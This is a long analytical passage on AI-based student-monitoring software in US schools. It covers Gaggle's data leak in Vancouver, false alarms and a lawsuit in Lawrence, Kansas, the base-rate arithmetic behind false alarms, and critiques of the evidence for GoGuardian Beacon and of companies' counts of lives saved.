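The 72-hour limit mostly protects old files. Records requests usually take longer than three days to fill, so under the new rule Bryan and Lurye would probably have reached a login page. The limit doesn't protect files during the first three days, when the writing is newest and a leak could do the most damage. Three days is also a long time for an emergency. Gaggle may have wanted to cover weekends, but if nobody has opened an urgent alert by the next morning, the school's slow response is a more serious problem than having to log in.

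Gaggle could reduce the risk by handling urgent and non-urgent alerts differently. It already phones contacts about urgent alerts and emails them about the rest, and a counselor who reads a non-urgent email on Monday morning has time to log in. For urgent alerts, a contact could sign in on her phone in advance and then open each file with a fingerprint. Someone would have to set this up for every contact and redo it whenever one changed phones. If a district forgot, an assistant principal could be unable to open an urgent alert at 2 a.m. Regular test alerts would help reveal such problems beforehand, along with out-of-date contacts.

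Bryan told KNKX that releasing the students' names violated federal student privacy law. The law's exceptions for emergencies and school contractors do not seem to cover giving files to reporters, but neither Bryan nor Lurye reported any official finding against the district. Enforcement may be weakening. Hurkadli and Stewart list the Student Privacy Policy Office among the parts of the Education Department that the Trump administration is moving, closing or reassigning.

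Washington's legislature considered a school surveillance bill in 2026. It would have stopped schools from suspending students or referring them to the police based solely on surveillance data, unless a person had investigated and considered the context (Washington State House of Representatives, *Bill Analysis SSB 5956*, 2026). The analysis describes no rule about who may open an alert, so the bill probably would not have prevented what happened in Vancouver.

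The bill would also have barred schools from giving the police information from monitoring software unless another law required it or there was an imminent likelihood of serious physical harm on school grounds or at a school event. A student in danger at home at night might not have qualified. The bill stalled, and the legislature returned it to the Senate Rules Committee in March 2026, according to BillTrack50.

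### What happened to students after alerts

A Vancouver counselor, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, told Bryan and Lurye that three or four Gaggle alerts came in each month and that the district contacted parents immediately in about half the cases. "A lot of times, families don't know," the counselor said. Another counselor, Chele Pierce, said that even a less serious alert gave her a chance to get to know a student she might not have met.

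Susan Enfield, the former superintendent of Highline, a district near Seattle, described a shy middle-school student who may have been a victim of trafficking. The student knew that staff could see what she typed, and she used her school computer to tell them about her situation and got help. Gaggle had listed Enfield as a reference in its 2021 letter, so she was not a neutral witness, but her account is specific and describes a benefit that a count of flags would miss. Highline has since stopped using Gaggle.

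The Vancouver files potentially revealed to school officials that at least six other students were gay, transgender or struggling with gender dysphoria, which is distress over a mismatch between a person's gender identity and their sex at birth. The students had not agreed to this disclosure, though some of the officials may already have known. Bryan and Lurye do not report what the officials did with the information.

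In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ+ advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had ended up outing a student to an unsupportive family. Glenn Thompson, then a senior in the district, told the board that a teacher had promised a student confidentiality for an assignment on mental health. The student was "blindsided" when Gaggle alerted school officials to what the student had written. According to Thompson, nobody in the class, including the teacher, knew that the school was trying out the software. Most staff in Durham had found Gaggle helpful, but the board voted in 2023 to stop using it.

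The risk to these students also depends on where they live. Hurkadli and Stewart note that more states are requiring schools to tell parents about a student's sexuality or gender identity. In those states, a counselor who learns this from a self-harm alert might have to tell the parents, even if she would otherwise have kept it private.

Shorter excerpts would protect some of these secrets, since a counselor may not need a whole diary entry to see that the student who wrote it is suicidal. But cutting context would also make mistakes more likely. In the Tennessee case, a reader who saw only the girl's last message would have missed the teasing that led up to it.

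Students who know about the monitoring react differently. The girl in Highline used it to ask for help. In Owasso, Oklahoma, Zoe Reiland stopped searching for anything personal on her Chromebook, even questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. The anonymous counselor in Vancouver said students there find ways around the software once they know it is flagging them. Telling students about the monitoring is fairer than hiding it, but some students in danger will then write where the school cannot see.

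### The district's defense and the families' doubts

Vancouver's school district apologized for releasing the files but says it needs Gaggle to protect students. Andy Meyer, a high school principal there, said he didn't think anyone could "put a price on protecting students." The district's latest contract costs $328,036 for three school years, or about $5 per student per year. Bryan and Lurye compare the total to the cost of one extra counselor. A counselor couldn't read the writing of about 22,000 students, but someone has to talk to the roughly 2,200 whom Gaggle reports in a year.

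Dacia Foster, Bryn's mother, praised the district's efforts to keep students safe but was troubled to learn about the released files. "But what are my options?" she asked. "What do I do? Pull my kid out of school?" She also said she wanted to avoid a school shooting or a suicide. Bryn was glad the school was being careful but thought it could be "a bit much."

Many parents never weigh the two because they don't know their school uses monitoring software. Bryan said that the notice is usually a small line in the technology form that families sign at the start of the year. Zoe's father, Tim Reiland, learned that Owasso used Gaggle only after he asked whether his daughter could bring her own laptop to school, a request the district refused.

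Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, argues that a school computer is the wrong place for unlimited self-exploration, and that if a student makes a threat on one, "the school's going to be held liable." His argument works best for students who have another computer at home. O'Daffer and colleagues concluded that companies monitor students more heavily when their only device comes from school. If those students followed Patterson's advice, they would have few private places to look up a question like the one about the boyfriend. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote RAND's report on these tools, told the reporters that constant surveillance would make it hard for young people to develop a private life and have room for mistakes.

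### When an outsider receives the alert

In Vancouver, students' private writing reached people outside the school staff, and students benefited mainly from Gaggle tightening access afterwards. According to Emma's lawyers, her parents in North Carolina learned that she was in danger because an alert reached a former counselor.

The reporters received a collection of past alerts that they had no way to act on. The other outsider, the former counselor, received a single alert while Emma was still in danger, and had the training to understand it. A time limit like Gaggle's would lock the old files but leave a new alert open to whoever received it.

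It would not protect the privacy of Emma's schoolmates, whose alerts may have gone to the same person for nine months. Requiring readers to log in with a current staff account would protect them. But if the former counselor was the only person receiving alerts, that rule could have left the alert about Emma unread. Before locking out former employees, a school should make sure a current one is receiving the alerts.

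## Lawrence, Kansas: how many alerts are false

The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, also used Gaggle. Lurye reported an Associated Press analysis of the district's alerts, based on data from a public records request. Over ten months, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

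### From launch to renewal

The school board approved Gaggle in August 2023 in a list of routine items that it normally passes without discussion. The district used a grant to pay for the three-year contract, which cost about $162,000, according to The Pitch's *‘Unapologetically loud’*. The software went live on November 20. In less than four weeks it flagged 408 items and sent 188 alerts, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*. Nine of those alerts were in the most urgent category, which triggers an immediate phone call, text and email. Almost all the others were "Questionable Content," a category for material that staff should review but that doesn't suggest an immediate threat. Some alerts were about college essays in which students described past struggles.

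The district had added mental health staff to its escalation lists without training them, so some began receiving alerts without knowing what they were or how to respond. Many alerts arrived outside school hours, and the superintendent, Anthony Lewis, apologized to staff. On December 1, one high school locked down briefly after an alert about threatening language in a student's email. Officials then determined that nobody had made a threat.

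Gaggle was still far more selective than the district's old filter, which only matched keywords. The district ran the two side by side, and in the same few weeks the old filter marked 546,572 items for review.

Students began to use "Gaggled" as a verb for being flagged by the software. One was Gaggled for having a PDF of *Romeo and Juliet*, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school board's spyware renewal leaves student journalists' concerns unresolved*. Natasha Torkzaban, an editor of the student newspaper, said she was flagged for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health." The software also removed photographs from art students' accounts, including one of a girl in a tank top looking in a mirror, and the school asked the students why they had child pornography.

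Gaggle's human reviewers are supposed to catch mistakes like these. The Kansas Reflector, a nonprofit news site whose article The Pitch republished, found job postings offering reviewers $10 an hour to check at least 250 items an hour, or about 14 seconds for each. A reviewer may be able to recognize *Romeo and Juliet* that quickly, but would have very little time to read a personal essay.

The newspaper's editors also found that Gaggle could block a student's email to a teacher, without notifying the student, if it contained a word such as "suicide." A student who had asked for help might have thought the teacher was ignoring them. The district said it had changed its settings to prevent this.

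District officials say the urgent alerts justify the software. By April 2024, Gaggle had analyzed more than 11 million items and alerted administrators to 31 imminent threats to students' well-being, a district spokesperson told The Lawrence Times (*Lawrence journalism students convince district to reverse course on AI surveillance*, 2024). Lewis said Gaggle had helped save lives. In July he gave different totals: 260,000 flagged items, 1,000 that the district had acted on, and 28 urgent cases. A running total shouldn't fall from 31 to 28, so the two counts probably use different definitions. Officials didn't describe individual cases, which protects students' privacy but leaves outsiders unable to judge how much danger the students were in.

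The share of alerts that were real therefore depends on what counts as real. Staff found something worth their attention in a little over a third of alerts, while about 3 percent involved imminent danger to a student or someone else, according to Lewis's figures.

The board voted six to one that month to renew the contract. The dissenting member, Carole Cadue-Blackwood, works in mental health and said she did not want to take away students' creativity, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school board approves renewal of Gaggle software*.

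### The students' lawsuit

Nine current and former students sued the district in federal court in August 2025. They allege that it violated the Fourth Amendment through "drag-net searches and seizures" of students' files without any suspicion of wrongdoing, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*. They also say the monitoring violated the First Amendment, partly because it let administrators see student journalists' work before publication. The district agreed in April 2024 to exempt the journalists, but the plaintiffs say it never honored the agreement. They want damages and an end to the monitoring.

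The district denies breaking the law. In a court filing described in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents*, it argues that students have no reasonable expectation of privacy on school-owned platforms and that Gaggle only flagged files and temporarily quarantined them. It also says the Children's Internet Protection Act permitted the monitoring and perhaps required it. The claim that the act required it looks weak, since the act does not call for scanning students' writing.

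The district also points out that students could have used Microsoft 365, which the school provided without monitoring. That may help it in court, but it weakens the safety argument, because a student in danger could have used Microsoft 365 too.

In 2025 the district replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without a board vote or public announcement. In April 2026 Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled that the switch did not end the case, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. She removed the school board and two administrators as defendants. She dismissed the graduates' requests for an order against the district because it no longer monitors them. In July she ordered the district to pay $113,480 in legal fees and costs for violating the state's open-records law when student journalists asked about the switch, according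 to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees*.

The main constitutional claims remain undecided. The case was ongoing at the end of September (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*), and the court has set a jury trial for January 4, 2027. The number of false alarms could matter at trial because, when the Supreme Court upheld drug tests for student athletes in 1995, it considered both how well the tests served their purpose and how much they intruded on privacy.

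### Why accurate software still sends false alarms

Even very accurate software produces many false alarms when it looks for something rare, so Gaggle's record in Lawrence doesn't prove that its software is bad.

Sensitivity is the share of students in danger whom the software flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of students not in danger whom it flags. The likelihood that an alert on a counselor's phone is real depends on both rates and also on how many students are in danger.

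A hypothetical district has 10,000 students, of whom 50 are in acute danger at some point in the year. Its software has a sensitivity of 80 percent, so it flags 40 of the 50 and misses 10. Even with a false-positive rate of only 1 percent, it also flags about 100 of the other 9,950 students. The counselor gets about 140 alerts, and only 29 percent of them are real.

The table changes one number at a time. To keep the arithmetic simple, it assumes one alert per flagged student.

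| Hypothetical district | Real alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 40 | 100 | 29% | 10 |
| Software catches every student in danger | 50 | 100 | 33% | 0 |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.1% | 40 | 10 | 80% | 10 |
| False-positive rate rises to 2% | 40 | 199 | 17% | 10 |
| Only 10 students are in danger | 8 | 100 | 7% | 2 |

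Perfect sensitivity barely changes the share of alerts that are real, because the 100 false alarms remain. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth raises that share greatly. The last row applies to a small or fortunate district, which could buy the same software as its neighbor and find it much less trustworthy.

The result for the first district is close to Lawrence's, but this is partly a coincidence, because the Lawrence figures count incidents, not students, and Gaggle also looks for drugs, bullying and nudity. The underlying problem is the same in both cases, since software can ignore almost everything students write and still send mostly false alarms. By July 2024 the district had acted on 1,000 items out of well over 11 million, or fewer than one in 10,000.

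### What false alarms cost

If staff in Lawrence spent 20 minutes on each of the 1,200 incidents, which is only a guess, they spent 400 hours in ten months, about 260 of them on non-issues. A district could reasonably spend that time if it saved even one student.

Frequent false alarms can also lead staff to answer alerts slowly or stop reading them, including real ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. Hospitals have long had this problem with patient monitors. It was a risk in the first weeks in Lawrence, when untrained staff got non-urgent messages in their free time, although no public account describes anyone there ignoring a serious alert. Board member Shannon Kimball said that by the July 2024 vote, staff had fixed the way the alerts went out.

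Alerts have also harmed students. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a nonprofit that campaigns against surveillance, describes a 13-year-old transgender student who wrote in a school assignment about a past suicide attempt and the therapy that followed. Gaggle reported him, and school officials "freaked out" about a crisis that was already over. He had been trying to confide in a teacher, and he may be less willing to do so again. Alerts have led to the arrest of other students or left their private writing accessible to outsiders.

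Students can also trust the software too much. The district says Gaggle did not monitor personal devices, but some students in Lawrence believed it could see everything, including texts on their own phones. Torkzaban said that when these students got a worrying message from a friend, they thought they didn't need to report it because a teacher could already see it.

### Whether one rescue is worth many false alarms

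A missed case can end in a child's death, which is worse than anything on the list above. A Gaggle spokesperson made this argument to The Lawrence Times, saying the company supports students' right to express themselves but that "in order to do so, they must be alive." Torkzaban replied, "We also want people to be alive." Anne Costello, a member of the Lawrence school board, put the company's argument more gently, saying that sometimes "you have to look at the trade for the greater good."

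The hypothetical district can put a number on that trade-off. Suppose it makes the software stricter, so that 60 percent of students in danger are flagged and 0.2 percent of the rest. The counselor now gets 30 real alerts and about 20 false ones. The stricter setting avoids 80 false alarms but misses 10 more students, so the original setting produced eight extra false alarms for each extra student it caught. Almost anyone would accept that if a false alarm means a short, kind conversation with a counselor, but the decision is much harder if it means a police officer at the door.

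But alert fatigue can wipe out the benefit. If the 140 alerts wear staff down until they overlook a quarter of them, staff respond to only 30 of the 40 real ones. The stricter setting would have reached the same number of students with a fifth of the false alarms, provided that staff answered every alert. A district choosing a setting should therefore ask how many alerts its staff can handle properly, and it should send non-urgent ones during working hours.

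The argument also assumes that real alerts lead to rescues. Gaggle told the Montana Legislature (2026) that in the 2024–25 school year it found 1,726 references to suicide or self-harm in Montana and saved 17 lives, or about one life for every 100 references. If that is true, the software is worth a great deal of wasted time. But Gaggle sells the alerts, and its count of lives saved depends on its own judgment of what would have happened without them.

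Some of Gaggle's evidence is hard to believe. In a 2024 request, *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*, Budington asked the Lawrence district for any records of attempts to check whether the software worked. Gaggle replied through the district, citing a survey in which educators said their safety platforms had helped prevent a median of one suicide for every 200 students over two years. In a district of 10,000 students, that would be 50 suicides prevented. About 1 in 10,000 Americans aged 15 to 19 dies by suicide each year, and the rate for younger children is lower, so a district that size would normally expect at most two deaths over two years. The educators may have counted every student they worried about as a prevented suicide.

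### Why nobody counts the missed cases

The Lawrence district told Budington that it had no audits of how well the software worked. It could offer only a summary of how many alerts Gaggle had sent, by category. Those records can help a district work out how many of its alerts were false, because each alert gives someone a reason to investigate and write down what they found. The district can't use them to work out how many students the software missed.

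A missed case produces no alert, so nobody investigates. The student may recover, or a friend may step in, without the school ever learning that anything was wrong. Even after a suicide attempt, the family may not tell the school, and staff may not think to check whether the student had written about it on a school account. If Emma's parents had found out about her plans some other way before March 17, her school might never have known that its software had missed anything.

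Test messages are the easiest way to look for missed cases. Student journalists in Lawrence tried this and found that Gaggle failed to detect some messages about self-harm, according to *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*. The editors say administrators told them to stop testing. The district's alert counts don't include missed cases, but it could have looked for them by running its own tests with dummy accounts and warning staff beforehand. Such tests only measure how the software handles sentences testers think of, though, and a real student may write something less direct or nothing at all.

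Staff could also read a random sample of the accounts that the software did not flag. In the hypothetical district, the 10 missed students are among about 9,860 unflagged students, so staff would have to read the private files of roughly 1,000 students to find one of them.

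## Whether monitoring reduces suicide: the GoGuardian Beacon county study

A school can't count the students its software misses, but death records include every known suicide, even when there was no alert. If monitoring saves many lives, youth suicide rates should be lower in the places that use it. A 2025 preprint, *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, tested this by comparing suicide data from 2018 to 2022 in 65 US counties that had sustained use of Beacon, GoGuardian's suicide-alert product, and 1,236 control counties. The two groups had similar youth suicide rates before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4 percent lower in the Beacon counties, and the gap remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for demographic and regional differences.

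### How the comparison works

The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other. Comparing the two groups only in 2021 and 2022 would be misleading if the Beacon counties had always had fewer suicides. Looking only at how rates changed in the Beacon counties would not show whether rates were changing everywhere. The rates in this example are invented, but they produce the same 26.4 percent gap.

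| Suicides per 100,000 young people | Before the pandemic | 2021–22 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon counties | 10 | 8.1 | −1.9 |
| Other counties | 10 | 11 | +1 |
| Difference | 0 | −2.9 | −2.9 |

The rate fell by 1.9 in the Beacon counties and rose by 1 in the others, so the estimated effect is 2.9 fewer deaths per 100,000. If the Beacon counties had started at 8.5 instead of 10, their rate in 2021–22 would still be 26.4 percent lower than the other counties' rate, but more than half of that gap would have existed before the pandemic, and the estimated effect would shrink to 1.4. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how similar the earlier rates were, and the abstract doesn't give them.

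The method also assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without Beacon, which nobody can observe directly. Similar rates beforehand make this assumption more plausible, but the data include only two full years before the pandemic, which is very little for establishing a trend.

### Who was counted, and who did the counting

Neither the abstract nor GoGuardian (2025), the company's announcement of the study, gives the ages that count as "youth" or the share of each county's students who had Beacon. Both affect how believable the result is. Suicide statistics often define youth as ages 10 to 24, but more than half of the deaths in that range are of people aged 20 to 24, nearly all of whom have left school. With that definition, even if every student had Beacon, it would have had to prevent more than half of school-age suicides to lower the county rate by 26.4 percent.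 If the study counted only school-age children but half of them had Beacon, the software would have had to prevent about 53 percent of suicides among the students who had it. Either effect would be extraordinary for software that can't monitor most of what teenagers write on their own phones.

The company's ties to the study are also unclear. GoGuardian's announcement refers to "researchers" as if they were outsiders, but a footnote begins "We analyzed county-level youth suicide data." That suggests company employees took part, though the wording may just be loose. The preprint appeared in April 2025 on medRxiv, a site for medical papers that journals have not yet reviewed. No journal version or published critique appears to exist.

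The researchers write in the abstract that "causal inferences are limited" and that digital monitoring "may enhance" broader prevention efforts. In May 2025, GoGuardian acknowledged the limits on causal inference but said the findings "strongly suggest" that tools like Beacon may play a meaningful role. By September, though the data had not changed, GoGuardian listed the 26 percent figure as part of Beacon's "proven track record of helping save lives" in a press release that cites a preprint under a different title.

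### What else could explain the gap

Counties that buy Beacon may differ from those that don't. Cammack, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Vital Signs*, a report from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), found that suicide rates in 2022 were lower in counties with higher health insurance coverage, better broadband access and higher incomes. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of any advantage that stays constant, and the researchers' adjustments may account for some of those that change. Neither does much to separate Beacon's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time. For example, a district that found the money for Beacon in 2020 may also have hired counselors that year or trained teachers to recognize warning signs.

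The word "sustained" raises a related problem. Districts that kept Beacon for years probably had enough staff to answer its alerts, while overwhelmed districts may have dropped it. If the study left out the districts that dropped Beacon, it measured the software in the districts best able to respond to its alerts, and a new customer might not get the same result.

The control counties also had monitoring. In December 2024, *The New York Times* estimated that almost half of American schoolchildren were subject to device monitoring for suicide or self-harm risk, as Reason reported. Many students in the control counties must have had Gaggle, Securly or another product. If those products also prevent suicides, the study understates the effect of monitoring. If they don't, Beacon would have to be far better than its competitors to have reduced suicides, and nobody has shown that it is.

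Small numbers of deaths also make the result harder to interpret. *Characterizing Online Activities Contributing to Suicide Mortality among Youth* (2025) gives a national rate of 11 suicides per 100,000 people aged 10 to 24 in 2021. At that rate, a county with 5,000 people of that age would average about one death every two years, so its annual rate would jump between zero and 20 per 100,000. If all 65 Beacon counties were that small, a 26.4 percent reduction would mean about 19 fewer deaths over two years. If each had 50,000 young people, it would mean about 189 fewer. The researchers' significance test is meant to rule out chance, which is much harder to do with the smaller number.

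Government statisticians also withhold county figures based on fewer than ten deaths. About 7,100 Americans aged 10 to 24 died by suicide in 2021, so no more than about 710 counties could have had ten or more of these deaths, but the study covers 1,301 counties. If it used that age range, the researchers must have combined several years, obtained restricted records or estimated the missing figures, any of which could affect the result.

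The pandemic complicates the comparison because it affected schools differently from place to place. Suicides among school-age children usually fall in the summer, when schools are closed, but those among young adults don't. Some schools were still teaching remotely in early 2021. If Beacon districts stayed remote longer, perhaps because their students already had laptops, they might have had fewer suicides for a reason unrelated to alerts. Remote teaching can't explain much of a gap in 2022, when nearly all schools were open, so separate results for the two years would help.

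Even a flawless county comparison could show only that fewer people died where schools had the software, not that any particular alert led to a rescue. To link alerts to rescues, researchers would need to know which students Beacon flagged, who responded and what happened to those students afterwards.

### Better tests

Earlier research on the Garrett Lee Smith grants, a federal program for youth suicide prevention, shows how to make a county study more convincing. According to MDedge's *U.S. youth suicide prevention saved nearly 900 lives*, researchers estimated that counties with funded programs had 882 fewer youth suicides than expected. They also checked adult suicides and youth deaths from other causes, which the program should not have affected, and found no difference between counties with and without funded programs.

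The Beacon researchers could do the same. School software should have almost no effect on suicide among 50-year-olds, so if adult suicides had also fallen by a quarter in the Beacon counties, the cause would have to be something else. They could also check whether suicides fell more in counties where a larger share of students had Beacon. The abstract mentions neither test.

One analysis put the grant program's effect at about 0.9 fewer deaths per 100,000 young people. At the 2021 national rate, Beacon's 26.4 percent reduction would be about 2.9 fewer, or three times as many. *Young adult suicide rate down 11% over 2.5 years* (Shastri, 2026) reports on a study of 988, the national crisis line. The study found that suicides among people aged 15 to 23 were 11 percent lower than projected in the line's first two and a half years, or nearly 4,400 fewer deaths. It has some of the same weaknesses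 as the Beacon study. States where more people used 988 may also have started other mental-health programs, and their suicide rates may already have been moving differently (AJMC, 2026). Still, it would be surprising if one company's alerts had more than twice the effect of a national crisis line.

A randomized trial would give stronger evidence. Among many districts that agreed to adopt monitoring, a lottery could decide which started a year earlier. If monitoring reduced suicides by 26 percent, the trial would need about 1.8 million student-years in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, assuming 11 deaths per 100,000 student-years and ignoring differences between districts. Companies that monitor millions of students could reach that number. Detecting a 10 percent reduction would require more than 13 million student-years in each group, so a trial might have to measure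 suicide attempts or emergency-room visits, which are far more common than deaths.

### What RAND and the pediatricians concluded

RAND's 2023 report, republished in 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*, looked at how schools use the software and what people think of it. The researchers reviewed existing studies and interviewed dozens of school staff, parents and others. Three of the researchers described the results in a TIME essay, *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (Paige, Boudreaux and Ayer, 2024).

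CSBA's *New research explores the use of AI tools* reports that school staff and health-care providers told RAND the software had identified students at imminent risk whom the school's other programs would probably have missed. K-12 Dive quoted RAND's conclusion that alerts "might provide new information that can allow proactive response and save lives."

Interviewees also described harm. One teacher described a student with a mental-health problem who was suspended instead of seeing a counselor. Many schools automatically sent suicide alerts to the police on weekends and holidays. WHYY reported that police in Baltimore responded to Beacon alerts when school staff were unavailable. Families who refused monitoring often had to provide their own computer, which many couldn't afford.

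Paige and her co-authors wrote in the essay that no study had followed up flagged students to see how many were really at risk, or measured how many at-risk students the software missed. Nobody had documented whether flagged students got care, either. That September, in RAND's *Equity and Social Policy* (2024), Paige wrote that for monitoring tools there was "limited systematic evidence that they work."

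District Administration began its summary of the report by saying that almost everyone agrees the tools can effectively identify at-risk students. Users' agreement is weak evidence that a product is accurate, especially when they rarely learn about the cases it missed.

The research on related tools has the same gap. In *Implementation Determinants and Outcomes of a Technology-Enabled Service Targeting Suicide Risk*, Adrian, Coifman and colleagues (2020) studied Quinn Therapeutic, a service that uses AI to estimate students' suicide risk from their social media posts. School staff would log in to a dashboard to see each student's risk level over time and the posts behind it. The researchers examined what prospective users thought of a prototype and what might keep a school from adopting it, including privacy. Their study can help a school plan such a service, but it wasn't designed to show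 whether one prevents suicide. The 2021 study of Bark data linked online risk factors to later suicide-related behavior, but it didn't show that alerts changed what happened. *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, from November 2025, concerns what parents do when a phone app warns them.

The American Academy of Pediatrics neither endorses the software nor tells schools to avoid it. In advice last updated in January 2025, the academy says it is "wise to consider any tool that may prevent unnecessary harm," despite the shortage of data on accuracy. It recommends that schools consult families and students before adopting a product, evaluate it fully before paying, and explain what it tracks and who can see the results. It also recommends that schools consider letting families opt out.

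That is sensible advice, but a single school can't do much to evaluate a product's effect on suicide, because most schools will go years without a student suicide whether or not they buy the software. RAND makes the more practical recommendation that schools record what happens after each alert, including false alarms, discipline and police involvement, and that companies share data with researchers. If a hundred districts kept such records in the same format, researchers could answer questions that they can't answer with one district's records.

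### How companies count the lives they save

Gaggle has for years published its own count of the suicides it says it has prevented. Employees who reviewed alerts started the tally in the summer of 2016, according to *Saving Students' Lives* (Yoegel, 2017). By the following April, they had counted 122 for that school year. The total for 2020–21 was 1,408.

Railton (2021) explains in *Suicide & Self-Harm*, a post on Gaggle's blog, that the company counts a life as saved if the district reports that it was or if the student had written a clear and definite plan. A student with a plan can therefore count as a life saved even if the district never tells Gaggle what happened. Such students need help urgently, but most people who plan suicide do not die by it. In the CDC's 2021 national survey, about 18 percent of high-school students said they had made a suicide plan in the past year, while about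 1 in 10,000 older teenagers die by suicide annually.

Gaggle's total also looks too high for the 5.2 million students it served that year. At the national rate for ages 10 to 24, a group that size would have about 570 suicides in a year, and schoolchildren would be expected to have fewer because they are younger. Gaggle claimed to have prevented almost two and a half times the 570 figure. That could be true only if its students would have been far more likely than other young Americans to die by suicide without Gaggle, and there is no obvious reason why they would be.

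Gaggle may still have saved lives. In 2020–21, the company identified 8,715 imminent threats among more than 142,000 incidents involving suicide or self-harm. If its alerts prevented a death in only 1 in 100 of those threats, Gaggle saved 87 lives. That fraction is a guess, but saving 87 lives would be very valuable, and the number is much easier to believe than 1,408.

Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) gives 1,088 lives saved in 2024–25 and 6,344 over five school years. This measure can be unstable. In figures Gaggle gave the Montana Legislature, the number of lives saved in the state more than doubled in a year, from 8 to 17, while references to suicide or self-harm rose only 13 percent. With numbers this small, the jump could be chance, but it could also reflect how often districts reported back or how reviewers judged what students wrote.

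In November 2026, GoGuardian still advertised on Beacon's product page that 18,623 students had been "prevented from physical harm", but that figure is the number of students flagged in alerts, not the number rescued.

The company's most striking local example is Neosho, a Missouri district with nearly 5,000 students. According to GoGuardian's *Beacon's Role in Saving Lives in Neosho Schools*, the district had eight suicides in the four years before it adopted Beacon, almost 30 times the national average rate. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reported an average of two student suicides a year before Beacon and none since. The district's former counseling director, who helps tell this story on GoGuardian's website, now works for the company.

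Eight deaths in four years in a district that size is about 40 per 100,000 a year, less than four times the national rate for ages 10 to 24. The company may have compared four years of deaths with a single year's national rate, used a rate for younger children, or done both.

The drop to zero is real, but districts are most likely to buy suicide-prevention software after their worst years, and exceptionally bad years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. At the national rate, a district of 5,000 would average about two suicides in four years and would have none in about one of every nine four-year periods. GoGuardian acknowledged in its September 2025 press release that Neosho also started community programs to meet students' physical and emotional needs. Beacon may have contributed, but the results from one district that made several changes at once can't show how much.

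### What a single rescue can prove

The December 2024 *Times* investigation by Ellen Barry examined the software in a Missouri district. Reason's summary focuses on the problems. The software flagged students for text messages about hunting trips, for historical research on the Ku Klux Klan and for Oscar Wilde's *The Importance of Being Earnest*. One administrator arrived at work to find 26 alerts triggered by students researching suicide for a class.

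In the most serious false alarm, a poem that a girl had written years earlier triggered an alert, and police woke her family in the middle of the night. She was in no danger, but the visit shook her. Her father described "people with guns coming to our house" and said the school had not sent a social worker.

Staff still found it hard to turn the software off, even for the summer. Talmage Clubbs, the district's director of counseling, told Barry that the consequence of doing so "is that somebody can die." His fear is understandable, but it would be just as strong if the software were useless, because staff who turned it off and then lost a student to suicide would wonder whether an alert could have helped.

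A well-documented rescue can show that the software flagged something no adult knew about, and that the alert reached someone in time for them to get to the child. RAND's interviews suggest that this has happened more than once. Interrupting an attempt can also save a life for good, since about nine in ten people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide. These cases are evidence that monitoring sometimes helps.

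A rescue can't show what would have happened without the alert. The student might have changed her mind, called a friend or gone to a parent, and even she may not know. It also can't show how often the software succeeds. A company that monitors millions of students could collect dozens of true stories every year even if its software missed most students in danger, because the families of those it missed have no reason to appear on the company's website.

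The night-time police visit shows that a false alarm can frighten a family, but it doesn't show how many such visits a district should expect. To decide whether the software does more good than harm, a school would need to know how often alerts help students, how often they lead to needless police visits, and how often a phone call to the parents could have replaced the police.
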